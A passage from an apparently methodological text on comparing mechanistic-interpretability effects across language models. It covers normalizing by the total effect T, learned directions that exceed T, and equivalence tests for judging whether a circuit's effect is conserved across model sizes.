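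Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe their measure as independent of scale, but this is only approximately true. For single-token answers, doubling every logit doubles β exactly, because the softmax denominators cancel. They do not cancel in s, which depends separately on the change in each answer's log-probability. The absolute value is a more serious problem for comparisons, because a direction that makes right answers more likely in one model and less likely in another can get the same score in both.

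### Pooling 48 standardized effects

The 16 models and three sets of statements give 48 combinations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pool them with a random-effects estimate, a method that medical researchers use to combine trials whose true effects may differ:

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

weight = 1 / (sampling variance of the effect + variance between combinations)

When the true effects differ a lot, the variance between combinations dominates the weights, so all the combinations count almost equally.

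With the stronger intervention, the direction from the paper's own method had a pooled effect of 0.44 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52). The direction from the simplest method, which takes the difference between the average states for true and false statements, had a pooled effect of 0.16. Both results come from the same models and statements, so this is reasonable evidence that the first direction has a more consistent effect on the output.

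The pooled effect is not evidence that the effect is the same size in every model. The estimated variance between combinations is 0.077 for the better direction, a standard deviation of 0.28. If the true effects follow a bell curve, only about two thirds of them lie between 0.16 and 0.72. The interval from 0.36 to 0.52 is narrow because it describes the average of 48 combinations. It is probably too narrow, since each model appears three times and most of the base models also appear in a chat-tuned version. A researcher who wants to know whether an effect is conserved needs the separate effects with their signs.

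### Fourteen models in units of T

Tanyel and Ayvaz divide every effect by T. They tested fourteen base models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. The tasks cover grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and sentences about who gave something to whom. Most test sets contain each sentence pair in both directions. A pair and its reverse are not independent, so Tanyel and Ayvaz treat them as one cluster and resample whole clusters to calculate intervals.

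They kept a combination of model and task only if it had at least 20 test clusters and the 95% interval for T lay entirely above zero. Of at most 1,260 combinations, 1,168 passed.

T must be positive because a negative T can make shares misleading. Without its start-of-text token, Gemma 2 had a T of about −15 on sentences about who gave something to whom. An intervention that moved the log odds by 7.5 towards the wrong name would then count as 0.5 T, which looks like a substantial share of a working mechanism. The rule excludes this case, but a researcher should also find out why T is negative, since here the cause was the prompt format.

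A T that passes the rule can still be too small to divide by. With many test pairs, T might be 0.2 with an interval from 0.1 to 0.3. An effect of 0.1 would then be anywhere from a third of T to all of it. Requiring a minimum size for T also makes sense when comparing models.

The rule also leaves different models with different tasks. Gemma-2-9B has 71 eligible tasks, and the other thirteen models average 84. A median over a model's eligible tasks can therefore differ between models just because the tasks differ. Restricting the comparison to tasks that every model passes avoids this, but the result then doesn't apply to models that can't do those tasks.

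T includes the effect of everything that differs between the two sentences. In six published agreement tasks, the noun changes along with its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the noun but kept its number, the log odds moved by 0.00 T on average, so T seems to measure the effect of number in these tasks.

### Learned directions that exceed T

Many researchers train a direction to find out which part of a hidden state matters. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied one such method, distributed alignment search, which copies only the component of the state along the learned direction from one run into the other. They applied it to the final hidden state, where copying the whole state gives an effect of exactly T. When the direction was trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective, copying only this component gave a significantly larger effect than copying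 the whole state in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 T, depending on the model.

An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose that changing the sentence moves the state by Δ = (1, 0), and that the log odds rise by 1 for each unit that the state moves along either coordinate, so w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes the log odds by 1. Copying only the component along a direction d of length 1 changes them by

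effect = (d · Δ)(d · w)

The direction halfway between Δ and w is about (0.92, 0.38). Copying along it moves the state by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the log odds by 1.21, whereas copying the whole state raises them by 1. The extra effect comes from the 0.35 in the second coordinate, where the two sentences do not differ. Copying the whole state also includes the rest of the change, which cancels that movement and lowers the log odds by 0.21.

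If the same two answers occur in every sentence pair, the largest effect of a single direction depends on one angle:

largest effect / T = ½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the unembedding direction. In the thirteen models without a logit cap, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a maximum of 3.3 T. The middle half of the angles ran from 73.1° to 83.2°, with maxima from 2.2 to 4.7 T. Multiplying a model's logits by a constant does not change the angle. So even after the logit scale has cancelled, two models can have quite different learned effects in units of T because their final states have different geometry.

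The training objective matters just as much. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same directions but trained them to match T, the effects differed from T by a median of only 3%. A comparison of learned effects between models therefore needs the same objective in each, and even then it partly measures how strongly that objective rewards a larger effect. In the published scores of CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, the median ratio of the learned effect to the effect of copying the whole state lies between 2.1 and 3.1 at all nine model sizes. Tanyel and Ayvaz give good evidence that this stable ratio comes largely from the objective rather than from the models.

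Other details of the training can also move the result above or below T. In every model, on sentences with twenty different names, the best single direction stayed below T, while copying 16 or more learned directions at once gave more than T. The result can also vary by chance between training runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained a published sentiment direction three times in each of seven models. The average effects ranged from 79% to 199% of T, but the interval included 100% in six of the seven. Without repeated training runs, a researcher could easily have mistaken that range for a difference between the models.

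### Probabilities and the size of T

A learned effect can also depend on how much probability the model gives the tokens, even when the researcher measures the effect in log odds. Tanyel and Ayvaz found this with negative-polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a word such as "no" earlier in the sentence. In one set of tasks, the original sentence allows "ever", and the patch should shift the model's preference to a different word. But the models give "ever" a median probability of only 0.003 to 0.006, even where it is allowed.

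Lowering the logit of "ever" by 1 raises the log odds of the other word by 1. But if "ever" has a probability of 0.005, the same change raises the other word's log-probability by only about 0.003. The cross-entropy used in training depends on that log-probability, so a direction that lowers "ever" barely reduces the loss. Yet lowering "ever" accounts for 79 to 95% of the largest possible effect. In 27 of the 112 combinations with these tasks, the learned direction did not significantly exceed T, although another direction did. Saturation can therefore affect a comparison in log odds through the training objective.

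Whether a learned effect exceeds T also depends on T itself. Suppose learned directions move the log odds by 8 in each of two models. If T is 7 in the first and 10 in the second, the effects are 1.1 T and 0.8 T. Reporting only that the effect exceeds T in the first model but not the second would make equal changes in behaviour look like a difference in mechanism.

### Effects fixed by construction

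Some normalized effects are close to 1 in every model because of how the researcher defines the intervention. Copying the entire final hidden state is one example. Copying the states at every position of one layer also gives exactly T if the sentences have the same length and later layers use only that layer's output.

Copying only the component of the final state along the unembedding direction w also gives almost exactly T, because that component is the only part of the change that affects the log odds, apart from small effects of the final normalization. In the formula above, setting d to w divided by its length gives w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz confirm that this direction gives T, as their theory predicts.

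If a researcher copies the unembedding direction in ten models and gets an effect close to T in all of them, this does not show that the models share a mechanism. Models that work out the number of the subject in completely different ways would give the same result. The close agreement confirms that she chose the right direction and calculated the effect correctly. Earlier we saw that pushing along this direction always has the expected sign, and here the normalized size is also known in advance. The same applies to a direction trained to produce an effect of T, if the training succeeds.

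In earlier layers, where the effect is not fixed in advance, researchers should compare the effect of a learned direction with that of copying the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B with the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." At the word "cherished" in layer 10, a learned direction moved the preference between "great" and "terrible" by 0.86 T, but copying the whole state moved it by only 0.09 T. When they kept all later attention weights as they were in the unpatched run, the learned direction's effect also fell to 0.09 T. The direction evidently works mostly by changing how much later layers attend to certain words, and copying the whole state hardly changes this.

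This was an extreme example of a common pattern. In six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. The median excess was 0.14 T. A learned effect of 0.86 T in two models would therefore be poor evidence that the word carries most of the preference in either model.

Even without training, these shares can exceed 1 and need not add up to 1. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at the adjective and the verb gave about 120% of T in two layers. The patched run combines states from both sentences, which can shift the preference further than either sentence does alone. "Share of T" is a useful description, but the shares are not parts of a fixed total.

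### Choosing a normalizer

T is the best default for measuring how much of a preference a component carries. It requires only two ordinary runs per sentence pair and no training, and it is large whenever the model's preference clearly depends on the sentence. It also has a clear meaning in each model. The variation between sentences, by contrast, depends on which sentences are chosen, and the effect of a random control can be close to zero.

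Researchers should report the raw effect and the normalizer as well as their ratio. Shih and colleagues give their reference effects, so readers can convert the shares back into log odds. Readers cannot convert a pooled standardized effect this way without the residual standard deviation for every combination.

The table assumes that the researcher measures effects as changes in log odds, which excludes the common offset. The clean-corrupted distance, which is the denominator of the recovery fraction, equals T if the corrupted run uses the counterfactual sentence, but not if the researcher adds noise instead.

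| Normalizer | What it removes | When it fails | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | Models differ in logit scale or strength of preference, and the question is about shares | By what factor does the intervention change the odds? |
| T | A constant logit scale and the strength of the preference | T is small or negative, or the method fixes the result in advance | How large is the effect compared with changing the whole input? |
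| Clean-corrupted distance | A constant logit scale and the size of the disruption | The distance is small, or the corruption disrupts the models in different ways | How much of the disruption does the patch repair? |
| All-layer patch | Most of the logit scale and the strength of the preference | The patch has little effect, or later answer tokens depend on unpatched parts of the prompt | How does a local change compare with restoring the last token's state throughout? |
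| Residual standard deviation | Most of the logit scale | Responses vary more between prompts in one model | How consistent is the effect across prompts? |
| Effect of a random control | A constant logit scale | The control's average effect is close to zero | Do the chosen components matter more than random ones? |
| Fitted temperature | Average overconfidence or underconfidence | One temperature doesn't fit the task, or one model is simply more accurate | How large would the effect be after correcting the model's calibration? |

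## When an effect counts as conserved

Suppose a component has an effect of 0.50 T in a small model and 0.40 T in a large one. Dividing by T has removed any constant logit scale, but the researcher still has to decide whether the two numbers are close enough to call the effect conserved. Studies that compare models use at least five criteria: whether the effect is significant in every model, whether it has the same sign in each, whether the same components take part, whether a circuit recovers some minimum share of the behaviour, and whether the effect is similar in size. Only the last bears directly on whether the component matters as much in one model as in the other, and it needs a different statistical test from the usual one.

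### Significance, sign, overlap and recovery

A significant result shows only that an effect is unlikely to be zero. Effects of 0.50 T and 0.15 T in two models, each with a standard error of 0.05 T, are both clearly significant, yet the first is more than three times the second. A significant result in one model and a nonsignificant result in another also don't show that the effect is present only in the first. With the same standard error, 0.12 T is significant at the 5% level and 0.08 T is not, but the difference of 0.04 T is smaller than its standard error of 0.07 T.

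A conserved effect must have the same sign in every model, and the logit scale can't change the sign. With few models, though, a shared sign is weak evidence. If an irrelevant component's effects had random signs, the signs would all match half the time across two models and about 3% of the time across six.

Components of the same kind can also have opposite effects in different models. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of words already in the text. In GPT-2 small, they hurt performance on sentences about John and Mary because they lower the probability of the correct name. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help, because they mostly lower the probability of the wrong name, which occurs twice. A researcher who only listed the kinds of heads in each model would miss this difference.

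Overlap between individual components is hard to define across model sizes. Pythia-410m has 24 layers of 16 attention heads and Pythia-1b has 16 layers of 8, so no head in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. A head's function can also change while a single model trains. Tigges and colleagues followed a head in Pythia-160m that began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model's performance hardly changed.

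Even repeated searches in one finished model find different components. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five unrelated words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model should repeat the sixth. The researchers tested five conditions, four bands of word frequency and a mixed sample. They searched each model for a circuit three times per condition, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same condition. But the circuits worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. On average, each model's circuits were 0.990 to 1.017 times as accurate on another set of words from the same condition as on their own set.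 Low overlap is poor evidence that two circuits work differently.

A minimum recovery is also a weak test because the search often guarantees it. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of a model's performance. Every circuit that such a search accepts recovers about the same amount, so recovery can't show whether the models differ. Circuit size can still vary, and its correlation with model size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 over four tasks.

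The result can also depend on what the researcher leaves intact. In Pythia-1.4b, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges common to all five conditions and retained 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. When they instead kept every outgoing connection of the components involved, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. This circuit would fail an 80% threshold under the first rule and pass it under the second.

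### Non-significant differences

Researchers who compare sizes often treat effects as the same if a test finds no significant difference between them. An experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues shows how wrong this can be. They tested whether the edges found only for one frequency band matter specifically for words in that band. They added these edges to the edges common to all conditions and measured how much accuracy rose on words from the same band and on words from the other conditions. The table gives the results for Pythia-1.4b under two choices of replacement values for the remaining edges.

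| Replacement values | Gain on the same band | Gain on other conditions | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a corrupted prompt | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.97 | 0.028 |
| Averages over corrupted prompts | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.66 | at least 0.093 |

A 3% difference is significant here and a 34% difference is not, because the p-value depends on the noise as well as the size of the difference, and the measurements with averages were noisier. In this model, the common edges alone also had almost no accuracy when averages replaced the rest, so the ratio of 0.66 is not very reliable. Bayat Makou and colleagues count the lack of significance as evidence against a band-specific advantage, but we don't know whether the two gains are similar.

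Their main test, which uses values from corrupted prompts, is more informative because they also report its power, which shows how large a difference it could easily have missed. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

A test can have this problem even if its name suggests otherwise. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose an "Equivalence" test that compares a circuit with the full model on each prompt and counts how often the circuit scores higher. The null hypothesis is that this happens half the time, within a small tolerance:

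|P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < ε

The circuit passes unless the data reject this hypothesis. A circuit that scores higher on 30% of prompts will pass if there are ten prompts but fail if there are 1,000. A circuit can therefore pass because the researcher tested too few prompts, although Shi and colleagues regard a pass as strong evidence for a circuit.

A count of wins also doesn't measure their size. A circuit fails if its logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt, but passes if it is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half. Failures are still informative, since the two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed and all four circuits from trained transformers failed.

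### Two one-sided tests

In a standard statistical equivalence test, the researcher starts by assuming that the effects differ by more than the equivalence margin, and claims equivalence only if the data provide enough evidence to reject that assumption.

For positive effects E₁ and E₂, each already divided by its own model's T, she calculates the logarithm of their ratio and its approximate standard error:

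L = ln(E₂ / E₁)

SE(L) = √((SE₁ / E₁)² + (SE₂ / E₂)²)

Logarithms make the comparison symmetric. A ratio of 0.80 is as far below 1 as a ratio of 1.25 is above it, and swapping the two models only changes the sign of L. With a margin of 0.80 to 1.25, the researcher runs two one-sided tests:

- She rejects "the ratio is 0.80 or less" if (L − ln 0.80) / SE(L) is above 1.645.
- She rejects "the ratio is 1.25 or more" if (ln 1.25 − L) / SE(L) is above 1.645.

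If she rejects both, she has shown equivalence. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for the ratio lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate. The true ratio can't lie beyond both limits at once, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is at most 5%.

Now suppose the effects of 0.50 and 0.40 each have a standard error of 0.05. They are ten and eight standard errors above zero, so both are highly significant. The ratio is 0.80, its logarithm is −0.223, and

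SE(L) = √(0.10² + 0.125²) = 0.160

The 90% interval for L runs from −0.486 to 0.040, which corresponds to a ratio between 0.61 and 1.04. The ratio's interval contains 1, and an ordinary test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the data don't show a difference. They don't show equivalence either, because the interval extends well below 0.80. The researcher can rule out that the large model's effect is at least 25% larger (p = 0.003), but not that it is at least 20% smaller (p = 0.5).

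These standard errors are too large to show equivalence for any pair of effects this size. Even if both estimates had been exactly 0.50, the interval would have been 0.79 to 1.26, which extends outside the equivalence range. An 80% chance of showing equivalence when both true effects are 0.50 requires standard errors of about 0.027 each, and therefore roughly three and a half times as many sentence pairs. A small study tends to give a result of "no difference" under an ordinary significance test but an inconclusive result under an equivalence test.

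The formula for SE(L) is an approximation that assumes both effects are several standard errors above zero and their errors are independent. Independence is doubtful if both models were given the same sentences. It is safer to draw sentence pairs at random with replacement a few thousand times, recompute the effect and T in both models from each draw, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ratio. Keeping each pair and its reverse together, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do, prevents the interval from being too narrow.

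### Choosing a margin

The range from 0.80 to 1.25 comes from drug regulation. Before approving a generic medicine, regulators usually compare its average concentration in the blood with the original's, and require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio to lie within this range. The rule is based on a medical judgement that, for most drugs, a difference of about 20% has no important effect on patients. Nobody has made a comparable judgement about attention heads, so a researcher who uses this margin has to justify it for her own question.

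Variation between training seeds would be a good basis for the margin. Suppose a developer trains three copies of the same small model with different random seeds, and a component carries 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56 T in them. The largest share is 1.4 times the smallest, so under a margin of 1.25 the effect would not count as conserved even between those two copies. It makes little sense to require a small model and a large one to agree more closely than copies of the small one do. However, very large variation between seeds does not justify an equally wide margin. If the share varied from 0.1 to 0.6 T, the effect would not be conserved even between copies, and there would be little point in comparing it across sizes.

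Variation between prompt sets is another basis for the margin, but it depends on how different the prompts are. In their agreement tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the sentence pairs so that each pair used the same subject noun, once in the singular and once in the plural. The median learned effect across the models ranged from 1.17 to 2.09 T with the original pairs and from 1.20 to 2.14 T with the new ones, a shift of under 3% at both ends. Changing the template made a much larger difference. In their sentiment tasks, the median learned effect was 3.35 T on pairs from the training template, but 0.83 T when they trained a direction on film reviews and tested it on another template. A claim meant to hold for any wording would need a margin wider than 1.25 or an average over many templates.

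The margin can also be chosen to suit the intended use. Take a model with a T of 5 and a clean logit difference of 2.2. Ablating a component with an effect of 0.50 T lowers the difference by 2.5 and flips the verb, but ablating one with an effect of 0.40 T lowers it by only 2.0 and leaves the verb unchanged. If the aim is to use results from a small model to predict which sentences will flip in a large one, even a margin of 0.80 to 1.25 may be too wide.

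The researcher needs to choose the margin and the normalizer before seeing the results, whatever the basis for the choice. Otherwise she can nearly always find a combination that makes the effects look equivalent.

### Learned effects in larger models

Few studies report enough to run this test, but Tanyel and Ayvaz do for the effects of directions trained with cross-entropy on the final hidden state. For each task, they divided the learned effect by T in two models of the same family, then took the logarithm of the ratio between the two results. They report the median over 84 tasks (86 for the comparison between the 7 and 32 billion parameter models), with a 95% interval from resampling the tasks. A 95% interval is wider than a 90% one, so if it fits inside the margin, the equivalence test also passes.

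| Models compared | Change in learned effect | 95% interval | Significant change? | Within 0.80–1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M and 6.9B | +15.8% | 14.1 to 18.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 7B | +18.1% | 13.0 to 21.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | +8.5% | 5.2 to 11.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama, 1B and 3B | +1.7% | −0.7 to 3.7% | No | Yes |
| Llama, 1B and 8B | +28.9% | 24.5 to 35.4% | Yes | Not shown |

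The learned effect is significantly larger in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest, but the increase is less than 25%, so the two effects are also equivalent under this margin. Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether the effect grows with size, and in Pythia it does. A researcher who asks whether it stays roughly the same can also answer yes from the same figures.

In Llama, the interval for the effect's growth from 1 to 8 billion parameters contains the 25% limit, so the growth is not shown to be either inside or outside the margin. A 90% interval might narrowly exclude the limit.

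The Qwen2.5 results show why comparing neighbouring sizes isn't enough. Growth of 18.1% and then 8.5% is within the margin at each step, but it comes to about 28% from the smallest model to the largest, which is outside the margin. The 28% is a rough figure because the sets of tasks differ slightly and medians don't multiply exactly. Since small steps can add up to a large change, every pair of models has to be within the margin, including the two most extreme.

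The result also depends on the normalizer. The largest effect of any single direction, in units of T, grows by 24% in Pythia, 30% in Qwen2.5 (up to 7 billion parameters) and 41% in Llama. The intervals for Qwen2.5 and Llama are entirely above 25%. If we divide the learned effect by this largest effect instead of T, it falls by 6 to 9% from the smallest to the largest of the three sizes in each family, and all three intervals are well inside the margin. So Llama's learned effect is equivalent across sizes when measured as a share of the largest possible effect, but has not been shown to be equivalent when measured in units of T.

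A median over tasks can hide large differences between them. In Qwen2.5, the learned effect grows by 29% on the tasks from CausalGym but falls by 1% on those from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, people and objects. In Llama, it grows by 52% on CausalGym and falls by 3% on RAVEL. A researcher studying grammar would therefore reach a different conclusion from one studying facts. On number agreement alone, the effect grows by 15% in Pythia, 17% in Qwen2.5 and 34% in Llama, but each of these figures comes from only six tasks and has no interval.

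Some models within a family also differ in more than size. In both Qwen2.5 and Llama, the two smaller models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and compute the logits, while the largest uses separate matrices. Meta also made the two smaller Llama models by pruning and distilling the 8-billion-parameter one. The Pythia models all use separate matrices, so they avoid the matrix confound, and their effects grow at about the same rate per doubling of size at both steps. The intervals account for the choice of tasks but not the training seed, because there is only one trained model of each size.

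Even a clear pass here wouldn't show that the models share a mechanism, because these directions act only on the final hidden state. To look for a shared mechanism, researchers need to run the test on components in earlier layers.

### A sequence of thresholds

The equivalence test only makes sense if the models pass some simpler checks. I​t is best to apply them in this order:

1. The model can do the task. On prompts like those in the experiment, it picks the right answer at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90%.
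2. The total effect T is clearly above zero and large enough to divide by.
3. The effect of the intervention has the same sign in every model, and no model's interval includes zero.
4. In every model, the effect exceeds that of a matched control, such as random heads with equally large output weights.
5. For every pair of models, the 90% interval for the ratio of normalized effects lies within the margin.

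A positive T doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task, because a constant bias towards "are" can make the model choose "are" after both sentences. The component may still carry information about number, but the model doesn't use that information well enough to choose the right verb.

An imprecise T usually makes the equivalence test impossible to pass. A relative error of 25% in one model's T is enough to give a ratio of 1 a 90% interval of about 0.66 to 1.51, unless errors in T and in the effect largely cancel. By checking T first, a researcher can find this out before running the whole experiment.

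For the control, she can count how many random sets of heads have a smaller effect than the chosen heads. Shi and colleagues use this idea in another test, which compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. If the chosen heads have a larger effect than all of 59 random sets, she can be 95% confident that their effect is larger than that of at least 95% of such sets, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. All 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found did better than 100 random ones with the same number of edges. This control is fairly easy to beat, since randomly chosen edges need not form a connected path from the input to the output. Shi and colleagues note that the choice of random circuits determines how demanding the test is.

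An effect counts as conserved only if it passes every check, so the researcher doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. Adding checks can only make the claim harder to support. Six models form 15 pairs, and one imprecise measurement is enough to make the result inconclusive, so comparing more models requires more prompts per model.

### Pythia-70m and the ability to do the task

Pythia-70m illustrates why a model's ability to do the task should be checked before comparing effects. On the copying task, it gave the right word in 30% of prompts with the rarest words and 67% of prompts with the most common words. The four larger models were right at least 92.9% of the time in every condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues call Pythia-70m a boundary case. They report its results but exclude it when estimating how much of the circuit's accuracy the widely shared edges recover, because its low accuracy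 makes the estimate unstable.

Including it would have changed the result of an equivalence test. The table gives the gain from band-specific edges on other conditions, divided by their gain on the band where the search found them. A ratio of 1 means the edges help as much on the other conditions as on that band.

| Model | Ratio | 95% interval | Within 0.80–1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.91 | Not shown |
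| Pythia-160m | 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.96 | Yes |
| Pythia-410m | 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.98 | Yes |
| Pythia-1b | 0.94 | 0.92 to 0.97 | Yes |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.99 | Yes |

Without the accuracy figures, a researcher could conclude that the smallest model has edges specialized for particular words and that this specialization disappears in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the low ratio may instead come from a noisier search. The smallest model fails at the task too often for us to determine which explanation is right.

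A model that fails one task may still learn another, so the researcher has to check each model on each task. Tigges and colleagues excluded Pythia-70m from their analysis of sentences about John and Mary because it doesn't learn the task. But in a subject-verb agreement task, the edges that most conditions shared recovered nearly all of the circuit's accuracy in all five models, including Pythia-70m. The researcher should also name the models she excludes, since an effect "conserved in every model" may otherwise mean every model in which the experiment worked.

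Alternatively, a researcher can keep the weak model and use only prompts that it gets right. This can work if she uses the same prompts for all the models. If she selects prompts separately for each model, as in RAVEL, the prompts differ between model sizes, which may explain part of any difference in the effect. Prompts that a weak model gets right may also be unusually easy.

### Verdicts for partial cases

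Many comparisons will pass some of the checks and fail others, and a plain "not conserved" would hide what the researcher has learned. These labels keep the different outcomes apart:

| Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A model can't do the task, or its T is too small or uncertain | Not testable in that model |
| The effect could be zero, or doesn't exceed the control | Not established in that model |
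| The effects are clearly different from zero but have opposite signs | Reversed |
| Signs and controls agree, but an interval for the ratio lies entirely outside the margin | Recurs at a different strength |
| Signs and controls agree, no interval lies entirely outside the margin, but at least one crosses a limit | Recurs, size unresolved |
| Every check passes | Conserved |

The effects of 0.50 and 0.40 T in the worked example would get the verdict "recurs, size unresolved" if they passed the earlier checks. More data could change it to any of the verdicts about size.

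The best evidence for recurrence across model sizes gets the same label. Tigges and colleagues examined how Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters choose between the names John and Mary. Working backwards from the output, they found heads that copy the right name or suppress the wrong one. Other heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, using input from heads that detect the repetition. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the relevant heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point in the circuit. These shares were generally above 50% in all the models tested, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output.

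Heads with shares this large would almost certainly beat a random control, so this is good evidence that the same algorithm recurs over a seventeenfold range of sizes. But "above 70%" could mean 72% in one model and 95% in another, and the ratio of those shares, 0.76, is outside the margin. The larger models' circuits also include duplicate-token heads, which detect that a name has occurred before, but Pythia-160m's circuit does not. So the whole algorithm can recur even if one of its components is not established in every model. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, and that they studied only one model family.

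### Objections to fixed thresholds

The 1.25 threshold is arbitrary, but a researcher who calls two effects "similar" also uses a threshold, and readers can't see what it is. If she reports the narrowest margin under which the effects would have passed, readers who prefer a different margin can apply it without repeating the experiment. For the learned effects above, the narrowest margin is about 0.85 to 1.18 in Pythia and 0.74 to 1.35 in Llama, based on their 95% intervals. For the worked example, it is 0.61 to 1.63.

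Sometimes the exact threshold makes no difference. On the copying task, any required accuracy between 68 and 92% would exclude Pythia-70m and keep the other four models. When a small change in a threshold changes the verdict, as it might for Llama's learned effects, the case is borderline.

A more serious objection is that a mechanism may recur at different strengths. A large model may have several heads that do the job of one head in a small model, so each contributes less even though the mechanism as a whole is just as important. Comparing too narrow a set of components can therefore be misleading. The edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in all five conditions retained 67% of the circuit's accuracy on their own in Pythia-160m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. Including all edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in each of the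 four larger models. Larger models seem to have more alternative routes, and the search picks different ones each time, so fewer edges appear in every condition.

This is a reason to test groups of components as well as single ones, but the size of an effect still matters. If a group carries 0.80 T in one model and 0.20 T in another, something else must account for most of the preference in the second model. The two models may well share a mechanism, and "recurs at a different strength" allows for that. But a researcher who used the small model to predict an ablation's effect in the large one would be wrong by a factor of four.
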